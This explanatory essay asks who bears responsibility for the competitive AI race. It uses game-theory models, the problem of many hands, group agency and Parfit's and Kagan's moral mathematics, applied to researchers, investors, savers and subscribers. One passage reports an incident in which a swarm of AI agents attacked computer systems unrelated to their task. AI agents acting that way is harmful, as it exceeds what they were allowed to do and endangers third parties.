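# Who is responsible for a competitive AI race: developers, investors and users

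## The AI race, its participants and the meanings of responsibility

The AI race is the competition among firms, and among the states behind them, to build more capable AI before anyone else does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the leading developers, and the rivalry between the United States and China influences much of government policy toward them. Caution puts a developer at a disadvantage, because a rival may release a better model while the developer spends three extra months testing its own. The participants include developers, investors and users. If the race ends in serious harm, quite possibly none of them will have chosen that result, and there will be so many of them that it will be hard to hold any one responsible. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands.

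### How careful firms end up in a careless race

Suppose two developers, Firm A and Firm B, are working on similar systems. Each can be cautious, testing thoroughly and holding a model back when something looks wrong, or go fast. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for the firms, with Firm A's number first.

| | Firm B is cautious | Firm B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is cautious | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
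| Firm A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Firm A does better by one point if it goes fast, whatever Firm B does. If B is cautious, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being cautious. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being cautious. B reasons in the same way, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being cautious. The managers of both firms may prefer the cautious outcome and still not reach it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested bank robbers who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does.

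Even if A is certain that B will be cautious, A still does better by going fast, so trust can help only after something changes the payoffs. Suppose that going fast alone brought only 2 instead of 4, because a regulator fined the firm or customers left it. A would then prefer caution if B is cautious (3 against 2) and speed if B is fast (1 against 0). This is a stag hunt, or assurance game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains that such a game has two stable outcomes, and that both players prefer the same one. A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks that B will be cautious with probability $p$, caution is worth $3p$ to A and speed is worth $2p + (1-p)$, so A should be cautious whenever $p$ is above one half.

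Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all writing from OpenAI, described this trap in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could push AI companies to invest less in safety than the companies themselves would like. They wrote that cooperation is more likely when firms have more confidence in each other, gain more if both are careful, lose less if they are careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and face a worse result if nobody is careful. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can also reward and punish each other, which moves a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt. Drug companies also gain from speed, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. They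 also admitted that the 4 in a table like this one is an assumption, since in many markets later entrants do better than the pioneer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an earlier attempt to model how much safety is lost in a race. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, $e$, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

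If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that gives up a sliver of safety gains $se/\mu$ per unit through a better chance of winning. It loses $1/n$ per unit, because it now runs more risk in the cases that it would have won anyway. The two balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

with full safety whenever this comes to 1 or more. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely. Nobody should read these percentages as forecasts, since they depend on the assumption that each unit of safety costs exactly one unit of capability. The directions are more interesting, and one of them is surprising: if the two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because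 a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front.

Newer work partly reverses that last result. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone). When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results seem to differ because teams in the older model choose only once and can use information only to decide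 when to take risks, while firms that keep adjusting their speed can use it to detect a rival that stops holding back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion, that fear of losing the race decides whether a player moves first. A catastrophe would hurt every player no matter who caused it, so that harm cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival do so. This raises the question of whether one firm's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe or only changes whose system causes it. Restraint seems to lower the chance where rivals are far behind or would also slow down, but not where a rival will arrive almost as soon anyway.

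Recent events fit the general picture of firms that would like a slower race but would lose out by slowing down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single Saturday in September 2026. But financial incentives favor speed. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, advertising a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. Even so, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, and Anthropic has put off the next round of training until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The bare table would not predict even these delays, so either its payoffs are too harsh or the people in charge care about things it leaves out, though a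 few months provide little evidence.

### An injury, a risk and a pace

People who ask who is responsible for "the AI race" may have different things in mind. The most familiar is responsibility for an injury caused by a particular product. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. An investigator could trace her death back through the vehicle, the safety driver and the company. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the safety driver alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. That outcome may be unfair, but it is clear what the dispute is about.

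Responsibility for a risk imposed on everyone is harder to assign, because there may be no victim yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), discusses an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. If he is right, a developer can expose millions of people to danger and avoid harming them only by luck, which does not settle whether it was entitled to take the risk.

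*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. No single product causes these effects, and a developer whose own models never hurt anyone can still speed up the whole field. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, for leading firms, "being ahead also accelerates the field."

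How much responsibility anyone bears under these last two headings depends on the size of the danger, which people dispute. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. A game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows why the size of the risk matters. Two players who always play safe expect 59 points each, while two who always play unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Unsafe play therefore leaves both better off as long as the risk of disaster stays below about 13%. This calculation leaves out bystanders, who might accept only a much lower risk.

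Some people hold that a fast race does more good than harm. Delay also harms people. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A country that slows down may also lose its lead to a less scrupulous one. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes a White House that backs the competition because it does not want to lose its edge over China. A race can also benefit the public even if its participants would like to escape it, just as a price war hurts shops but helps their customers. If the optimists are right, people who speed up AI deserve some credit, and the case for blaming them over the pace fails. But Herzberg's family would still have a complaint, even if self-driving cars save lives overall.

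### Five meanings of "responsible"

The word "responsible" is as hard to define as the things it applies to. Suppose a restaurant guest with a nut allergy orders a curry. The waiter asks the cook whether it contains nuts. The cook, who has not checked, says no, and the guest has a severe reaction.

The waiter carried the plate to the table and so has *causal responsibility*, which means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one was at fault. The cook has *blameworthiness*, which means deserving moral criticism, because a cook knows about allergies and could easily have read the label. The owner was asleep at home and did nothing wrong, but may still have *liability*, a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, because the law often makes employers pay for their employees' carelessness. The manager must explain the kitchen's procedures to a food inspector who can close the restaurant.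 This is *accountability*, the requirement to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A nurse at the next table, who has an adrenaline pen, had no part in the accident but now has a duty to help. This duty is a *forward-looking responsibility*, which can fall on people who are not to blame for anything.

In real cases, one person usually bears several of these kinds of responsibility, so they are easy to confuse. The distinctions come largely from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose scheme Porter and colleagues adapt for AI. Philosophers' labels vary, and Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for deserving resentment and blame, which is closer to blameworthiness in the sense above. The law and morality also treat causes differently. Moral responsibility generally requires a causal contribution, but *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a person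 can bear vicarious responsibility without contributing causally, as the sleeping owner does.

These differences have practical consequences for the AI race. Liability usually arises only after harm occurs, so a developer that takes a risk and causes no harm may owe nobody any money. A regulator can still demand an explanation before anything goes wrong. Someone who is not to blame for the speed of the race may still have a duty to help slow it, if slowing it is the right thing to do.

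### When blame is fair

Blame has the strictest requirements of the five. On the usual view, a person is to blame for an outcome only if they contributed to it, had enough control to do otherwise, and knew or could have foreseen what might follow. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of some duty or standard of care. The cook meets all four conditions, but the waiter fails the knowledge condition because the waiter asked and was given a false answer.

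These conditions are harder to apply to a race than to a kitchen. Porter and colleagues set a low bar for contribution, which a cause meets if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, even if it is not the main cause. Control comes in degrees. Huamani and Chan observe that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time, but whether a rival's refusal to slow down excuses a company is a separate question. Knowledge varies most of all. Askell and colleagues note that even experts struggle to predict the failures of neural networks, and that ordinary customers have little chance of judging how safe a system is. The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) have a weak claim to ignorance, because the statement warns that AI development could accelerate beyond human control and that competition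 discourages any company from slowing down alone.

### Four people in the race

Four imaginary participants make these questions more concrete. The first is a researcher at a large developer who trains frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. The researcher's work directly improves the systems, and few people outside the company know as much about what can go wrong. The researcher can refuse a project or resign, but does not set the company's pace.

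An investor backed the same developer when it was small and now has a seat on its board. The investor sees internal reports that the public does not, votes on major decisions and stands to become very rich if the company wins.

A saver puts part of each month's wages into an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, including some that build AI. The saver didn't choose these companies and might struggle to name them. If another AI developer goes public and joins the list, the saver will become a part-owner of it too without deciding to.

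Finally, a subscriber pays 20 dollars a month for an AI assistant and uses it to draft letters and fix spreadsheets. The subscriber has read a few alarming headlines, has no way to check them, and can cancel at any time.

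## Many contributors and no obvious culprit

The researcher, the investor, the saver and the subscriber can each point to thousands of other people who also keep the race going. This is known as the problem of many hands, a name that comes from *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. He was writing about governments, where many officials contribute to each policy in many ways.

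People often blame either whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort responsibility. The person in charge may have had no way of knowing about a mistake, and blaming everyone treats an official who fought a bad decision like one who pushed it through. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

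More people meet these tests than one might expect. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) considers an oil executive who contributed less to a spill than the rig workers did. The executive can still be one of its most important causes if the contribution was a neglect of duty. Ignorance may not be an excuse, because the executive did not need to foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure, only that crews under pressure to finish quickly tend to skip steps. By the same standard, the head of an AI company who brings a release forward by three months may not know which tests the staff will shorten, but can foresee that they will shorten some.

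In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing, where she saw many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* connects these barriers to a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all had some part in the machine. The other three barriers are that software makers tend to treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it, often in terms that customers accept without reading. AI has renewed some of these habits. For example, "the model hallucinated" can accurately describe an error, but it leaves out the people who decided to sell a model that hallucinates.

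### How developers see their own part

*Excuses, excuses* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2025) examines whether such excuses work for the people who build AI. It compares what developers said about their moral agency in existing studies with Thompson's and Nissenbaum's analyses. It concludes that developers consider themselves responsible for more than their job descriptions require, but that they lack a community that could examine their choices, and that their workplaces often make it hard to act on their principles.

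Griffin has also interviewed more than 40 developers for a PhD, according to Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*. In one set of 40 interviews from 2022, 17 developers said they could pause a project or withdraw part of a product to investigate a possible harm. Another 13 could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. (The interviewer did not ask the other three.) Some developers therefore have a much better claim than others to have had no choice. Griffin thinks legal responsibility should rest with companies or their chief executives, but that developers should still have to account for what they build.

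*Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020) found a similar tendency to pass responsibility along. The practitioners interviewed thought that powerful organisations set the limits, that they themselves turned those limits into software, and that users and machines determined what happened next.

Studies like these can show what developers believe about their responsibility, or at least what they will tell an interviewer, but not how much responsibility they have. A developer who claims to have played only a small part may be right. People who volunteer to discuss ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and interviews across many industries reveal little about the few people who train frontier models under pressure from rivals.

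A developer who describes a danger to an interviewer can't later claim to have been unaware of it. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reaches the conclusion in its title, and finds that workplace culture stops engineers from acting on what they know. The researchers still plan to test this in a larger survey. If the finding holds, a good part of the blame belongs to the managers who create that culture.

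### Harm that nobody could foresee

AI also raises a different problem, the responsibility gap. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer normally hands control to the user through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. A machine that keeps learning after its sale can behave in ways the manual doesn't describe. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around an apartment and injures a child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop and the parents had no reason to expect it, so perhaps nobody had enough control to be responsible.

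In a problem of many hands, several people are responsible, but it is hard to work out how much responsibility each has. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights. This differs from a true responsibility gap, in which an investigator who knew every fact would still find nobody at fault.

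An AI race can easily create a problem of many hands without a responsibility gap. Suppose five developers each test new models for twelve weeks. One cuts this to eight weeks to get ahead, the others follow, and two years later all five test for only two weeks. Then a criminal uses one of their models to shut down a hospital's computers, exploiting a fault that the old tests reliably caught. Engineers fully understand the fault, and their colleagues had warned that shorter tests would miss such faults. But five boards, their staff and the investors who wanted earlier releases all helped to make two-week tests normal.

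*Mele's Digital Zygote* cites the philosopher Peter Königs's proposal that responsibility gaps can exist only where harm does not result from carelessness or malice, which would rule out a gap here. But carelessness usually requires foreseeable harm, and people often can't predict what a neural network will do. Kiener (2022), in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era*, suggests that it may not be enough to know in general terms that self-driving cars sometimes hit people. Thompson's standard for executives is less demanding.

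Thompson's standard seems right for judging a decision to take a risk. A landlord who removes a building's smoke alarms does not know which apartment will burn, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers. A responsibility gap is more plausible where a developer took every reasonable precaution and the machine did something nobody had thought of.

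Kiener counts the problem of many hands among the causes of responsibility gaps, since each person involved has very little control over the result. But people who have little control over a race can still have a great deal of control over their own contribution to it. Kiener also points out that people who do not deserve blame may still be accountable, in that they owe others an explanation.

### When the company itself is to blame

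If no single employee seems to deserve much blame, perhaps the company does. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can be a moral agent because it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for when a decision counts as the company's own. A crowd has no such rules, but when a company's board votes to release a model, the company has decided to release it, even if some directors voted against it.

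In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the reasons on each side, and have enough control to act on its judgement. An AI developer with a safety team, a written release policy and a board that can cancel a launch appears to meet all three.

List and Pettit use a puzzle called the discursive dilemma to argue that a company's judgement is not just the sum of its directors' judgements. Suppose three directors agree to release a model only if the tests were thorough and the safeguards will hold.

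| | Were the tests thorough? | Will the safeguards hold? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. If the board votes directly on the release, it holds the model back, although no majority accepts either of the possible reasons for doing so. The board could not then give a coherent explanation to a regulator who asked for one. If the board instead votes on the two reasons and bases its decision on the results, it releases a model that two of the three directors want to hold back.

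Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, on logically connected questions like these, no rule can accept whatever consistent opinions each member holds, count all members equally, treat all questions alike and still always produce complete and consistent answers. A company that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes adopt a position that most of its directors reject. This is why List and Pettit think a group can have a mind of its own.

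The board might also vote on a third question, such as whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If each director says no to a different question, all three pass by two votes to one, and the board releases a model that every director thinks it should hold back. In 2007, Pettit described a case with the same structure, in which employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) reports that Pettit called this a "problem of no hands", meaning that the group is responsible but none of its members is.

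Individualists object that only people can deliberate, feel guilt or suffer punishment, so "the company decided" must be shorthand for what some people did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a related worry, that blaming a group for harm only a few members caused may be unfair to the rest. Thompson doubts that much depends on whether organisations are moral agents. Whether or not they are, a court can fine a company and individual people will feel the consequences.

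A more practical worry is that blaming the company lets its members escape blame. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, deliberately avoided blaming individuals in its 567-page report. Thompson criticises this choice and thinks it made the report a poor guide for future officials. An inquiry into an AI disaster could likewise blame "the culture at the company" without blaming any individual.

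Pettit replies that blaming a company does not reduce the blame its members may deserve. They may also be at fault for designing a bad procedure, going along with it or carrying out the decision. He adds that if nobody ever held companies responsible, people could set up companies to do harm without anyone being to blame.

This reply is convincing in principle, and it weakens Pettit's example. Three directors who watch their board release a model they all consider unsafe can ask for another vote. If they say nothing, they are to blame for their silence, whatever the procedure required. In practice, holding the company responsible could still shield individuals, because an investigator who has already secured a large fine from the company may have little reason to keep looking.

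### Whether a race can be responsible

OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each decide to delay a model, but they, their rivals and two governments have no procedure for deciding anything together. The race is therefore not a group agent by French's test or by List and Pettit's. Like a traffic jam, it can't deserve blame, even if it caused a disaster.

People without a common procedure may still be at fault together. In a 1970 article, the philosopher Virginia Held imagined strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another. Together they could easily stop the attack, and any reasonable person would see that they should. Held argued that this random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act. In another of her examples, a building collapses on a man and the passers-by disagree about how to free him. Held would blame them for failing to organise themselves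 to choose a method.

Later philosophers disagree about who has the duty in such cases. Stephanie Collins argues that only agents can have duties, and an unorganised collection is not an agent. Instead, each bystander has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks the bystanders can hold a duty jointly without first becoming an organisation, if together they are able to help and have good reason to think in terms of what "we" can do. Suppose the researcher spends a year trying to persuade colleagues at rival firms to support a common testing standard, and fails. On Collins's view, the researcher has probably done everything that duty required. On Schwenkenbecher's view, the researcher may also be beyond criticism, but the researchers together have not met their joint duty.

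The leading developers resemble the passers-by at the collapsed building. There are only a few of them, they know each other, and they disagree about what to do. They can also communicate quickly, as their near-simultaneous endorsements of a slower pace showed, so they can't say they had no chance to organise. But Held's passengers have little to lose by helping once the others join in, whereas a firm in a prisoner's dilemma still gains by going fast after its rivals have agreed to be cautious. For AI companies, a duty to organise would have to include seeking an arrangement that penalises firms that break the agreement.

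Held's argument is harder to extend to the saver and the subscriber, who are among many millions and have no obvious way to coordinate. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that all people share responsibility for discovering common problems, discussing them and making sure that someone is assigned to solve them. A subscriber can do a little of this by taking part in public debate. But a duty this broad is very easy to meet, and Thompson warns that probably nobody will do anything if everyone is responsible.

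### Blame that nobody bears

Suppose the race ends in disaster and an inquiry gives every person and company exactly the blame they deserve. Thompson thinks the total blame could still fall short of the harm. If fifty people each made a mistake that would normally earn a reprimand, and thousands of people died, fifty reprimands would seem like a feeble response.

Part of this puzzle arises even when only one person is involved, because harm can greatly exceed fault. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds may kill a family or reach home safely, and is equally careless either way. Harm that exceeds the sum of fifty people's faults therefore does not prove that some blame is missing.

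Philosophers use the term "responsibility void" for a more extreme case, in which people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees think other philosophers have been too quick to find such voids. On their approach, a person can be responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it and had another option that was less likely to contribute. The directors of an AI company that cut its tests to two weeks had such an option, since they could have kept the longer tests. Their case is therefore not a responsibility void unless competition excuses them completely.

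A race is more likely to break responsibility into pieces. One executive may be responsible for starting the cuts in testing, another for following, an investor for threatening to withdraw money, and an engineer for failing to report a fault. Each is responsible for some feature of the disaster and nobody is responsible for all of it. (Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher, argued that people can also act wrongly because of what they do together, even if no single contribution has a noticeable effect.)

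Thompson suggests giving named people the job, in advance, of looking for dangerous flaws in an organisation's structure and getting them fixed. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which are hard to combine because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. A board can appoint them within a single AI company, but for the race as a whole, governments would have to appoint them or the competitors would have to agree on them.

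## Whether one contribution makes a moral difference

The subscriber may agree that the AI race is dangerous and still see no reason to cancel. A large developer has millions of customers, and it will not delay its next model because one of them stopped paying 20 dollars a month. The subscriber could put the reasoning like this:

1. If I cancel, the race will go on just as fast and end in the same way.
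2. If an act makes an outcome no worse, the act is not wrong because of that outcome.
3. So my subscription is not wrong because of the race.

This is the argument from insignificance. Its conclusion is narrow, since the subscription could still be wrong for another reason, such as the subscriber owing the money to a friend. The argument applies even if nobody would take the subscriber's place and the developer would have one customer fewer. But every other customer can argue the same way. If ten million people do, they give the developer 2.4 billion dollars a year, and the argument implies that none of them has done anything wrong by helping to pay for the race.

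The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky divides the replies by which premise they reject. Some philosophers deny the first premise and argue that a single act does make a difference, or at least might. Others accept that it makes none but argue that people can still have a reason to act differently.

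### Five mistakes in moral mathematics

Much of this debate goes back to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which describes five mistakes people make when they think about the combined effects of many acts.

Parfit concluded that people should compare what will happen if they act with what will happen if they don't. The first mistake is to divide the outcome into equal shares instead. Suppose that floodwater has trapped 100 miners, and that four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four rescuers are already on their way, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If five rescuers share the credit equally, each saves 20 lives, so joining seems better than saving ten. But the miners will be saved anyway, so a fifth rescuer who joins lets ten people die needlessly. Equal shares can also make a contribution look too small. If only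 four people can reach the platform, each one's share is 25 lives, so it seems better for one of them to leave and save 50 people elsewhere. But then all 100 miners would die. For the same reason, dividing the harm of the AI race by the number of subscribers doesn't show how much one subscriber contributes to it.

That comparison seems to help the subscriber, but Parfit thought it a second mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither gunman made the man any worse off. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly, so Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.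 It has to be the smallest because the man would also have lived if both gunmen and some uninvolved third person had acted differently, and that doesn't make the third person responsible. If Parfit is right, the second premise is false, and it could be wrong to subscribe even if cancelling would change nothing.

The third mistake is to ignore small chances. Parfit cited estimates that one vote in a large, closely divided American state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. The country then had about 200 million people, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice what the average American would gain from that candidate's victory. Similarly, a nuclear engineer would be reckless to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, especially if each of a reactor's many parts poses that risk every day.

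The last two mistakes are to ignore effects because they are very small or because nobody can perceive them. Suppose a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will divide the water equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he won't notice if he is already getting a fair amount. The people with the water clearly ought to pour it in anyway.

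In Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers each used to have one victim, whom they left in severe pain by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any of them feel noticeably worse. Parfit thought that each torturer was acting just as wrongly as before, and he gave two possible explanations. Pain may be able to get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer adds a thousand tiny amounts of pain that add up to a lot. Or each torturer may act wrongly because of what they all do together. In 1984 Parfit believed that pain could worsen unnoticeably, but he recommended the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it.

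### A change of mind in 1988

Four years later, Parfit withdrew that recommendation in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are always enough to explain what is wrong.

Parfit first distinguished what a person ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe. Blame depends on the second. If neither gunman knew about the other, each is to blame for firing a shot that he had every reason to think would kill. If they planned the murder together, each is to blame for making it more likely that the other would shoot. Neither explanation requires that the group itself acted wrongly, apart from its members. In the hardest case, each gunman was certain that the other would fire, though they had made no agreement. Parfit thought that blame might then depend on why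 they fired.

The case of the torturers needed a different argument. Suppose a torturer's nephew visits while the torturers are on holiday and could press the button when the machines are already halfway up. His uncle tells him not to worry, because lightning turned them up and not the other torturers. Parfit could not see how that would make pressing the button any better, since the effect on the victims would be the same. If the nephew acts wrongly without belonging to a group, membership of a group can't be what makes the torturers' acts wrong.

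The appeal to groups also depends on judging the effects of individual acts, which it was meant to replace. To decide who belongs to a harmful group, we have to ask whose acts have some effect, however small. To decide how strong a reason each member has to stop, we have to ask how much harm that member adds. Dividing the total harm equally gives the wrong answer whenever later contributions do less damage than earlier ones.

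Parfit still thought it could be useful to think about groups, because this makes small effects easier to notice. People find it hard to feel strongly about a tiny effect on each of a million strangers. He also suggested imagining that all the small effects of an act fall on one person. A driver who would never make one neighbour breathe a whole year's exhaust should not feel better about spreading the same harm over a city.

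How wrong an act is may depend on more than the total harm it causes. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, imagines a thousand people who each give a barely noticeable shock to a thousand victims, with no victim receiving more than one. Each person causes as much pain in total as a torturer who gives equally weak shocks to victims whom everyone else is shocking too. But nobody is in agony, and McMahan thinks that these people act less wrongly than the torturer. He agrees that it makes no difference whether the rest of a victim's pain comes from other torturers or from insect bites. In his view, the torturer's act is so serious because it knowingly adds to a terrible harm. If so, a subscriber who adds very slightly to a catastrophe acts more wrongly than one who causes the same total harm through millions of small annoyances.

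### A small chance of a large harm

If the 1988 draft is right, the subscriber can't be at fault merely for being one of many customers, and a critic has to dispute the first premise. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, does this with the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th causes 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, or one chicken on average.

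The same reasoning applies to a developer that builds one new data centre for every 100,000 subscriptions. Each subscription has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a new data centre. If the data centre speeds up the race and so does harm $H$, the expected harm of one subscription is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times H.$$

If one subscription has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the whole harm, its expected harm is the same as if it directly caused 1/100,000 of that harm.

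Kagan points out that either every customer makes a difference or no customer does, so it is not quite right to say that only the 100,000th does. If exactly 300,000 people subscribe, any one of them could have prevented the third data centre by staying away, but if 340,000 subscribe, no single customer could have. Customers seldom know which situation they are in. On Kagan's view, a subscriber who somehow knew that the total was 340,000 could keep paying, unless this encouraged other people to subscribe.

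If subscriber numbers are rising fast, one person is more likely to affect when a data centre opens than whether it opens. Suppose the developer gains 100,000 subscribers a month and opens a data centre each month. One extra subscriber then brings each opening forward by about 26 seconds, or 1/100,000 of a month, so the expected effect is the same as before. This case may be closer to a real AI race, where much of the harm is supposed to come from speed.

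Subscribing may still be justified, because it also does some good. Suppose the subscriber pays 240 dollars a year for a service worth 400 to them, a gain of 160. If each data centre does 5 million dollars' worth of harm a year, the expected harm of one subscription is 50 dollars, and subscribing does more good than harm. At 50 million, the expected harm is 500 dollars and the subscriber should cancel. Nobody knows the real figure, and people who think faster AI is good for the world would say it is negative.

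The calculation also requires that at least one contribution trigger a difference in the outcome. It would fail for a torture machine with a thousand switches if no single switch changed how the victim felt. Kagan argues that such a machine is impossible. If the victim were asked after each switch whether they were in pain, they would say no at the start and yes at the end. The answer must therefore change at some switch, and whoever turned that switch made a noticeable difference. Spiekermann (2014) doubts this argument in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*. People may be unable to tell the first shade of a colour from the second, or the second from the third, and still see that the first and third are different. Pain may work in the same way, so that each step feels the same as the one before although the whole series ends in agony.

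This dispute probably matters less for AI than for torture machines. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, objected that pain is a poor model for most real cases, in which people increase a risk, for example by exposing others to low doses of a dangerous chemical. Someone who adds one in a billion to the chance of an AI disaster is likewise increasing the risk of something everybody would notice, rather than causing a pain too faint to feel.

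### When there is slack in the system

The weak point in the data centre calculation is the figure of 1 in 100,000. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, shows why with the example of Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest in his stove. Selling more than 18,000 would trigger the printing of an extra 5,000 shirts the next month. But a customer who knows all this can be practically certain that sales won't reach exactly 18,001. The chance of causing the extra 5,000 shirts is therefore far below 1 in 5,000, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero, even though Richard prints more than one shirt for every shirt he sells.

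A developer might be in Richard's position. It could have room for two million subscribers, serve a steady 1.5 million, and plan to expand only at 1.8 million. Or it might build data centres mainly because its rivals do, and hardly look at its subscription numbers. In either case, the expected harm of one more subscription could be negligible even if the average harm per subscription were large.

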